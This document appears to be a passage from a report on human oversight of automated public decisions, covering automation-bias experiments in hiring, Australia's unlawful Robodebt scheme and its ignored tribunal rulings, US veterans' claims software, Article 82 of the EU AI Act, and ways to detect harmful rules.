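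In one study, some professionals made decisions without AI. Others saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the professionals using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they still followed it as much as those using the fair model followed theirs.

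Without AI, the professionals had slightly favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, and the generic model turned it into discrimination against women. Yet even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. So a recommendation can change who gets hired overall even if reviewers often reject it.

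An employer that used the generic model for real hiring would in effect apply an unlawful rule, and a formal check of each grade would not reveal this. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

One suspected cause is selective adherence, in which people follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, gave participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They found no automation bias in two experiments. In the second, however, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant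 difference.

The Commission's experiment gives this explanation only mixed support. According to its conclusion, the professionals followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched theirs. But in the analysis, their preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with either model or with no model. They seem to have added their prejudices to the model's rather than using the model selectively.

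In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened applicants for 16 occupations, choosing three of five résumés within four minutes. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, they selected white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant could still be swayed by the bias in some circumstances.

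The contrast with the Commission's 55% may come from the choice of candidates. Wilson and colleagues made the white and non-white candidates about equally qualified, so participants had little else to go on and lost little by accepting the recommendation. This also meant that hardly any single choice was wrong given the information in the file, and the discrimination appeared only when the researchers counted the choices. An arbitrator who rules on one urgent case at a time is therefore badly placed to discover it, however conscientious she is, and an agency would have to look for it in the totals across many cases.

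### Wrong advice and missing paperwork

Experiments with simple right and wrong answers give a less alarming picture of automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often made the opposite error of rejecting correct advice.

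These rates may understate how often reviewers miss harmful cases. The 9.0% is 143 cases out of the whole sample of 1,592. If some participants received correct advice or none, the rate among those who received wrong advice was higher. The experiment also tested only advice that people could follow or reject, but a reviewer can just as easily miss a case that the software never flagged.

AI can help reviewers with some kinds of checking. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people reviewing requests for default judgments, which a court can give a creditor when the debtor has not responded. The reviewers checked whether the paperwork met legal requirements, such as evidence that the debtor had agreed to the debt. With the assistant, their average accuracy rose by 6% and the time per requirement fell by more than a quarter.

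That result is useful for finding mistakes because both accuracy and speed improve, but only in the formal check. If a debtor did not respond because she was in intensive care, the creditor's documents could still meet every requirement. The time saved would help her only if the court used some of it to find out why she had not responded.

### The conditions that seem to help

The successful reviewers in these studies had several advantages at once, and the researchers rarely separated their effects. The table lists what these studies tested and what they only suggest. Other research may have tested more.

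| Condition | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|
| Information that the software lacks | Inferred from both child-welfare studies |
| Contact with the person affected | No direct test |
| Independent judgement before seeing the output | No direct test |
| Enough time | Inferred from the hotline; earlier studies link time pressure to over-reliance |
| Protection for staff who disagree | Recommended, but no test |
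| A test of one's own biases beforehand | Tested in the hiring experiment, with some benefit |
| A model that ignores gender and nationality | Tested in the Commission's experiment, with partial success |

Access to information the software lacks is the best-supported explanation of how reviewers could catch harmful cases, because it would let them do better than software that processes the recorded data perfectly well. An official reviewing the robbed worker's case, for example, needs to learn about the robbery.

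Contact with the person affected is the obvious way to learn such facts, but neither child-welfare study tested it. The workers were screening reports to decide whether anybody should visit the family. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, most reports came from professionals such as teachers, police officers and doctors. The Dutch pensions agency's telephone calls are encouraging, but there was no comparison group. Contact could also introduce bias if reviewers are more generous to people who speak well.

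Reviewers who reach a view before seeing the software's answer should be less swayed by a wrong recommendation. Wilson and colleagues' participants chose evenly when they had no recommendation, so a first judgement might have given them something fair to compare the AI's recommendation with. This is an inference, since nobody in the experiment recorded a choice and then saw the AI's. Judging first would not help when the software has applied a valid rule and the reviewer starts from the same file, because the reviewer would also find that the robbed worker's wage exceeds the limit.

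In the same experiment, some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link social groups with particular ideas. Taking the test could increase by 13% their selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes. The gain is modest, but adding a short test to reviewers' training is inexpensive.

Making reviewers aware of the danger seems to help less. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had been warned that the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but they still followed that model as much as others followed the fair one. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped a little, but it clearly did not solve the problem.

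Reviewers almost certainly need time, since a doctor who signs a refusal in about a second cannot look for missing facts. They may need only minutes, which is what the teams in the randomised trial had for each family. Those teams shared the work, typically with one member searching a database while another took notes. The tool also improved equity more in larger teams, although larger teams may have differed in other ways. In a benefits office, two people spending five minutes each on a refusal might do better than one person spending ten, but that is a guess.

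Staff also need to be able to disagree without being penalised. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm the careers of staff who have throughput targets, and that training should include cases known to be wrong. Interviews with 13 volunteers from the Commission's experiment suggest why this matters. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer, put its interests before their own view of fairness, and did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

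The Allegheny workers had to ask a supervisor before dropping a call labeled mandatory, but they still dropped 43% of the calls that were wrongly labeled mandatory. A mild obstacle to overrides may therefore be tolerable if supervisors are willing to approve them. De-Arteaga and colleagues also mention research in which making people answerable to others reduced automation bias. An agency can hold staff accountable while protecting them by asking for reasons both when they approve a harsh refusal and when they overturn one. Requiring an explanation only for overrides would make it easier for staff to agree with the software.

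### Better design or more overrides

Green's second objection is that human oversight makes bad algorithms look acceptable. An agency can answer criticism of a faulty system by pointing to the employee who has the final say, and can blame that employee when something goes wrong. Green would therefore require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate before using it for high-stakes decisions, and to provide evidence that any proposed human oversight works. They could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

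The Commission's experiment supports him on discrimination, because it compared a better design with human correction of a worse one. Removing gender and nationality from the model eliminated the gender bias in the professionals' choices, while relying on them to correct the generic model failed. The removal also reduced the models' measured accuracy from about 0.91 to 0.845, and bias by nationality remained. But a change to the model reaches every applicant, including those who would never complain, before anyone suffers.

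The case for human review is that designers cannot list every exception in advance. Green himself accepts this premise, writing that algorithms follow predetermined rules and cannot adapt to novel or marginal circumstances. He also rejects simply abandoning human oversight and leaving governments to depend on algorithms alone. In a case study of credit lending, HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, similarly calls human judgement indispensable for ambiguous loan applications. These arguments support giving someone the power to override the software, but they do not establish that the person will use it well.

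Green's approach suits a recurring exception such as funeral deposits, which an agency can write into the rule. It does little for the robbed worker, because no one conducting a sensible public review would have asked about a theft on payday.

Green's demand for evidence affects new and existing systems differently. If an agency proposes to automate a benefit and promises that officials will catch harmful refusals, it should have to prove that they can. Where software is already refusing people, waiting for that proof before appointing an arbitrator leaves those people with nothing. An arbitrator who finds only a third of the harmful refusals is still worth having if a wrong exception costs the agency R370. But the agency should not use the arbitrator to justify a harsher rule.

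### Decisions that were correct under the rule

None of these experiments asked reviewers to find decisions that were valid under a binding rule and still did needless harm.

| Study | Who decided | What was wrong with the output |
|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Hotline workers | Mistakes caused by wrong data |
| Grimon and Mills | Child-protection teams | Nothing, but accurate scores left out other considerations |
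| Gaudeul and colleagues | Human-resources and banking professionals | The generic model discriminated, which resembles an unlawful rule |
| Wilson and colleagues | 528 participants in a hiring task | The simulated AI discriminated, which also resembles an unlawful rule |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Members of the public and cadets | Mistaken advice |
| *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* | Reviewers of court papers | Possible mistakes, such as missing legal requirements |

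The gap results partly from how researchers score decisions. The West Point experiment counts rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion. If researchers scored benefit refusals the same way and defined the correct answer as whatever the rule requires, an official who noticed that the robbed worker could not eat and paid her anyway would score lower than one who got a perfect score by refusing everyone above the threshold.

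A better experiment would record two answers for each case: what the rule requires, and whether the result causes severe harm that is not necessary for the rule's purpose. A hardship clause would allow reviewers to act lawfully on the second answer. Researchers could let half the reviewers phone the applicant and give the other half only the file.

Such a test need not be large, provided that it contains enough harmful cases. If reviewers with only the file found a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of them and those who could phone found *p*<sub>2</sub>, the usual approximation for the number of harmful cases needed in each group is

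*n* = 7.84 × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)².

The 7.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5% significance level. With rates of 30% and 50%, *n* is about 90 harmful cases per group. If these had to be found among ordinary decisions, and one decision in 1,000 were harmful, each group would have to review about 90,000 decisions. With the hypothetical flag described earlier, of which about 3.85% of referrals were harmful, each group would still have to review about 2,300 referrals.

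Researchers could avoid this by mixing realistic invented cases into the reviewers' normal work, with an actor answering the phone for each applicant. The researchers would know which cases were harmful, and no real family would have to wait for the results. They should also include applicants who have no special hardship but argue well, because a reviewer who says yes to every caller would find all 90 harmful cases.

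The results would show only how well reviewers handle the harmful cases they receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, points out that oversight also depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers. If the telephone raised the share of harmful cases they caught from 30% to 50%, but the agency's trigger sent them only one harmful case in five, the whole procedure would catch 10% of the harmful decisions instead of 6%.

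## What happens after the ruling

A procedure that catches only one harmful decision in ten can still help people affected by the other nine if the agency uses each ruling to look for others in the same position. Otherwise, one person gets relief and the software keeps issuing the same decision to others like them.

### Restoring the person's position

Cancelling a decision does not by itself undo what the agency has done because of it. Under Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering supposed overpayments of benefits, the government deducted money from people's current benefits, took their tax refunds and sent debt collectors after those who did not respond. It also added a 10% recovery fee without justification, according to Kyrou (2024) in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*.

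Suppose a tribunal cancels a woman's A$1,500 debt and the A$150 fee after she has repaid half of each. The agency owes her A$825 and must also recall the other half from the debt collector, or she will keep getting letters demanding it. The refund does not cover what she lost in the meantime, such as a car she sold cheaply to make the payments.

An arbitrator should also record how long an exception lasts. If an official pays a month's grant to a worker robbed on payday, the software can safely refuse her again once her next wage arrives. But a student whose estranged father refuses to contribute needs the same exception every year, and without a note on her record she would have to win it again each time.

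### Why one person's success leaves others unprotected

A ruling normally binds the agency only in the case it decides. Suppose a faulty method produces 10,000 debts of A$1,500 each, 2% of the people appeal, and all of them win. The agency cancels 200 debts worth A$300,000 and keeps its claims to the other A$14.7 million. If it took one of these defeats to a higher court and lost again, it could lose the whole amount, while accepting the defeat costs it A$1,500. An agency that cares only about money therefore does best to cancel the debts of those who win and not publicize the rulings.

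If the agency does want to find the others, the difficulty depends on what went wrong.

| What was wrong | How to find similar cases | What may need to change |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake in the data | Search for decisions that used the same faulty records | The data |
| An unlawful rule | List every decision made under the rule | The rule and the software |
| A valid rule that did needless harm | Ask people with similar records about the missing fact | The rule, or only the individual decisions |

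A database search can find the people affected by a mistake or an unlawful rule because the recorded data *x* usually identifies them. When a valid rule does needless harm, the relevant fact is in *z*, which nobody recorded. SASSA could list refused applicants who had one unusually large deposit and ask each of them what it was for. It has no similar clue to who else was robbed on payday, so it would have to ask about sudden losses in every refusal letter.

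The search takes time, and the agency can place a hold on the whole group while it looks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that the agency generally refrain from recovering a debt while somebody disputes it. That protects people who complain, but to protect the rest, the agency would have to suspend every debt based on the disputed method.

### Robodebt's unheeded rulings

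Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015 and moved to an online platform in September 2016. It took a person's annual earnings from tax records, divided them equally among the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.

Suppose a casual worker earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. Averaging her earnings over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would infer that she had hidden A$1,000 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits, and would demand repayment unless she could prove otherwise.

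Robodebt was unlawful because social security law required the department to use a person's actual fortnightly income, except in very rare cases. In-house lawyers had warned in December 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging income was inconsistent with the law. Robodebt is therefore an example of failed feedback rather than of a valid rule that did needless harm.

People who received a debt notice could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. The first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions. Between 2016 and 2022 it made 431 decisions that questioned the use of averaging, according to Kyrou's account of the Royal Commission's findings. Some held that the resulting debts were unlawful. In about 114 other decisions the tribunal accepted averaging, but according to The Canberra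 Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Commission found that it had not considered the statutory provisions that might make averaging unlawful.

Before ruling in March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, put specific questions of law to the department and invited it to defend its method at the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered. Carney held that averaging was unlawful and set the debt aside.

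The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, but the department did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases. It kept averaging because not every tribunal member had rejected the method. One reason given in a May 2018 recommendation against challenging another ruling was that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Second-tier decisions were usually published, so accepting defeat in the first tier kept the problem private.

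The rulings did not reach the people who could have stopped the robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission found that nobody had told the department's secretary about them. The official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Carney ruled the same way four more times in 2017, and that September he learned that the government would not renew his appointment. The Commission did not find enough evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. His private rulings had not led the Department of Social Services to seek outside legal advice, but an article he published on the scheme in 2018, together with another tribunal decision, did. The lawyers' draft advice of August 2018 also found averaging impermissible, but nobody had it finalised or acted on it.

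A review of the whole scheme also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found, on the balance of probabilities, that an official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. The Commission did not refer her for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

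In September 2019, two and a half years after Carney's first ruling, the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful, and the practice stopped shortly afterwards. The scheme formally ended in June 2020. That year the government announced that it would refund 470,000 wrongly issued debts worth A$721 million, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither*.

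The 431 decisions amount to about one for every 1,100 of those debts. If each had cancelled a debt of average size, the government would have lost about A$660,000, less than 0.1% of the eventual refunds. The tribunal helped most of the people who brought this argument to it, but nearly everyone else had to wait for the government to abandon the method.

### Publishing rulings and acting on them

Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024 with the Administrative Review Tribunal. The new body must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. A senior panel can issue guidance decisions, which most members must take into account in similar cases. The government also revived the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog for the whole system. The council had lost its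 funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

Kyrou believes the tribunal would have taken steps to address Robodebt by March 2017 under these rules. He headed the old tribunal when he said this, which gave him a stake in its replacement. He concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling by the senior panel by offering to settle.

When one side asks for a second review of a decision by Centrelink, Australia's benefits service, up to 81% of cases settle, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). The Ombudsman examined four agencies and found that none gave much attention to analysing why cases settled. Some settle because the claimant produces a missing document. Others may settle because the agency knows it would lose, and those cases are the most likely to reveal a faulty rule.

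Even a public ruling may change little. In August 2024 the old tribunal decided a case called FTXB, which cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services recalculated certain debts. In October the department announced that it would review the affected debts according to its own interpretation of the law. A department that believes a tribunal is wrong can appeal and let a court decide. The Federal Court said in 2021 that the government could have avoided much of Robodebt's hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them.

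### Errors in US veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) publishes counts of the errors its reviewers find, but the counts do not show what caused them. The department pays disability compensation to veterans and has a legal duty to help them gather evidence. Its Automated Decision Support tool, introduced in December 2021, collects medical records, searches them for keywords and writes a summary. It also orders a medical examination if it finds too little evidence. An employee then decides the claim, using the summary as a reference.

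KSL published an investigation by The Beam, a newsroom at Arizona State University, into the tool. The VA recorded over 66,000 evidence-gathering errors in fiscal 2021 and over 329,000 in fiscal 2026. By April 2026 the VA was using the tool for up to 50,000 decisions a month, and it plans to use the tool for 90% of claims by the end of 2027.

The department denies that the tool is to blame. Its press secretary, Quinn Slaven, said there was "no evidence" that it was causing errors, and that reviewers found more errors because the number of refusals sent to them had quadrupled since 2020. If reviews had quadrupled and reviewers had found errors at the same rate, errors would have risen from 66,000 to 264,000, which would account for three quarters of the increase. This estimate favors the department because it assumes that all the growth in reviews since 2020 came after fiscal 2021.

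The share of decisions that reviewers sent back also rose, from about 23% to 35%, and more reviews alone would not cause that. But the mix of cases may have changed. For example, veterans' lawyers may have become better at choosing which refusals to challenge, or the claims may have become more complicated.

The published figures do not separate automated errors from human ones, so they cannot show whether the tool is responsible. In a 2025 appeal over asthma, a judge found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and the veteran's treatment records. Employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool often missed details. These accounts show that the tool makes mistakes, but not that it makes more than the employees who used to search the files.

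A better test would compare error rates for medical conditions the tool covers with rates for similar conditions it doesn't cover, before and after its introduction. The VA has expanded the tool gradually, so it may have the data for this.

The VA also points to a sample of its decisions, which were close to 94% accurate in April 2026, against a target of 96%. That sample includes both approvals and refusals. Suppose it contained 700 approvals and 300 refusals, and all 60 errors were in the refusals. Accuracy would still be 94%, but one in five refusals would be wrong.

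Randy Leger Diaz, a former Marine, asked for a review after the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) refused most of his claims. The reviewer found that the department had failed to gather evidence as the law required, and Diaz eventually received compensation for some of his conditions. The VA records such errors only when somebody challenges a decision, so veterans who gave up after the same error receive no remedy and are not counted in the statistics.

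### When exceptions should prompt a review of the rule

For hardship exceptions, an agency can use the number it grants as a warning about the rule. Suppose a rule normally leads to two exceptions a month. If people's misfortunes are independent, the monthly number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of *k* or more exceptions is

*P*(*X* ≥ *k*) = 1 − Σ *e*<sup>−*λ*</sup> *λ*<sup>*j*</sup> / *j*!,

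where *λ* is the usual monthly average and the sum runs over every *j* from 0 to *k* − 1. With *λ* = 2 and *k* = 8, the probability is about 0.0011. Chance alone would therefore produce eight or more exceptions about once in 900 months, or 75 years, so a month with eight is a good reason to review the rule.

The rule may still be sound. A local factory may have closed, or a legal-aid office may have told all its clients about the hardship clause in the same week, so somebody has to read the cases before changing anything. An agency that watches 500 such rules should also expect a false alarm about every two months.

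The monthly threshold of eight exceptions reacts slowly to a moderate change. If the average doubles from two exceptions a month to four, the chance of reaching eight in any month is only about 5%, and the agency would wait 20 months on average for the alarm. The agency could also count exceptions in six-month blocks and review the rule when a block reaches 24. That would detect the doubling within six months slightly more than half the time, compared with 27% for the monthly threshold, and would still rarely give a false alarm.

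A threshold of this kind cannot detect a rule that has always been harsh, because the exceptions it causes are already part of the average. If the rule led to eight exceptions a month from the start, eight would look normal. The count also omits people who never ask for an exception, and it would stay low if the arbitrator refused nearly every request. The agency should therefore count requests as well as exceptions, and review the rule after a single case if the harm was grave enough.

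A single tribunal ruling that a rule is unlawful is reason enough to examine the rule. The reasoning in Carney's first ruling applied to every debt calculated by averaging, so waiting for seven more rulings would only have produced more unlawful debts.

An agency that writes the exception into the rule after a review also has to change its software. Australia failed to do this when it relaxed its rules on cancelling unemployment payments.

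### Article 82 of the EU AI Act

An agency may be unwilling to review its own system. Article 82 of the EU AI Act lets an outside authority act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. This power is unusual because regulators generally have to find a breach first.

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 82*, the procedure has several steps:

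1. The national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, evaluates the system and consults the relevant public body.
2. If it finds that the system complies but presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the operator to remove the risk without undue delay. It may set a deadline.
3. The provider or other operator must correct every copy of the system that it has made available in the EU.
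4. The member state immediately informs the Commission and the other member states.
5. The Commission consults those involved, decides whether the measure is justified and, if necessary, proposes others.

The correction must cover every copy, so one finding can protect people who never complained. But the article does not require anyone to reopen past decisions or compensate the people they harmed. It also sets no fixed deadline for any step, so it is suited to changing a system rather than helping someone before an eviction.

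Article 82 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general date of application. It may be of little use for welfare and credit systems before the main duties for those systems begin in December 2027, because until then they have few requirements to comply with. It will also do little about harm caused by a statute. If parliament has set an income threshold, an authority can order changes to the software that applies it, but the operator presumably cannot pay people whom the statute excludes.

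### Reviewing the arbitrator

Arbitrators make mistakes too, and appeals expose only some of them. A claimant who loses may appeal, but one who wins an exception she did not need has no reason to, and the agency may not challenge it. A reviewer should therefore read a random sample of both granted and refused requests, preferably without knowing how the arbitrator ruled.

Disagreement between arbitrators is also worth investigating. In the decisions that the Royal Commission counted, tribunal members questioned averaging in 79% of cases (431 of 545) and accepted it in the rest. Different facts may explain some of this disagreement, but people with similar debts could evidently win or lose depending on who heard the case. The new tribunal's senior panel can settle such disagreements.

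Performance targets need careful design because they can reward agencies for avoiding rulings. Comcare, the Australian government's workers' compensation agency, sets a target for the share of tribunal cases that end successfully. The Ombudsman praises its overall strategy, which Comcare credits with cutting its open cases from 805 to 397 in three and a half years. Resolving cases sooner is good for claimants, but an agency could also improve its success rate by settling its weakest cases before a ruling, which would leave the rule behind those cases unexamined.

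### Exceptions and emergency powers that outlast their purpose

Making exceptions easier to get also makes them easier to exploit. Someone could report a new emergency every month and collect a provisional grant each time. At R370 a month, that comes to R4,440 a year. An obvious response is to limit each person to two emergency grants a year.

However, some honest people have more than two real emergencies in a year. If each recipient has a 2% chance of one in any month, about 150 in every 100,000 will have at least three in a year. The true number would probably be higher, because one misfortune often leads to another. A third request should therefore go to a different official, who can read the log of the first two, rather than be refused automatically. If the same person keeps needing the same exception, the rule may be at fault.

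Emergency powers can also become permanent because other arrangements come to depend on them. Elem and Talmon point out that some legal provisions in Israel may be valid only during the state of emergency, so the government has a reason to renew it even after the original danger has passed. An agency could get into a similar position if it suspended an income check during a crisis and then reassigned the staff who handled the results. Extending the suspension would be easier than finding new staff to restore the check.

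An expiry date forces somebody to make that choice openly. Anyone who wants to extend a suspension should have to give new reasons, and preferably someone else should approve the extension. The Polish constitutional principles that Elem and Talmon summarise suggest checking whether the emergency measure is still a last resort, is proportionate, and helps to restore normal conditions. Balancer, which could no longer freeze many of its older pools when the 2025 theft began, gave emergency powers in its third version to a dedicated group with a limited mandate.

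Some protections should not expire automatically. Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, marks the files of people who may have difficulty dealing with the agency, and the Royal Commission recommended removing any feature that lets these markers expire automatically. Before removing a marker, staff should contact the person and confirm that the difficulty is over. If a sick claimant's marker expired on a fixed date, she might start receiving demands that she could not answer.

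A log should record who ordered each hold or exception, on what ground, what it changed and when it ended. The log also helps expose capture of the arbitrator, but only if somebody reads it. The department had the tribunal's rulings throughout Robodebt, and its lawyers reviewed them. According to the Ombudsman, Services Australia now has a branch that examines each incoming tribunal decision for wider implications.

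Someone other than the person who used an emergency power should review its use afterwards, with access to the full record. After the failed investigation of 2017, the Royal Commission recommended a legal duty for officials to help the Ombudsman and a log of the Ombudsman's communications with agencies. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since carried out the Royal Commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Those measures would make it harder for an official to mislead a reviewer. A reviewer should still ask for the original documents, such as the 2014 legal advice and the instructions behind it, rather than rely on an agency's summary.
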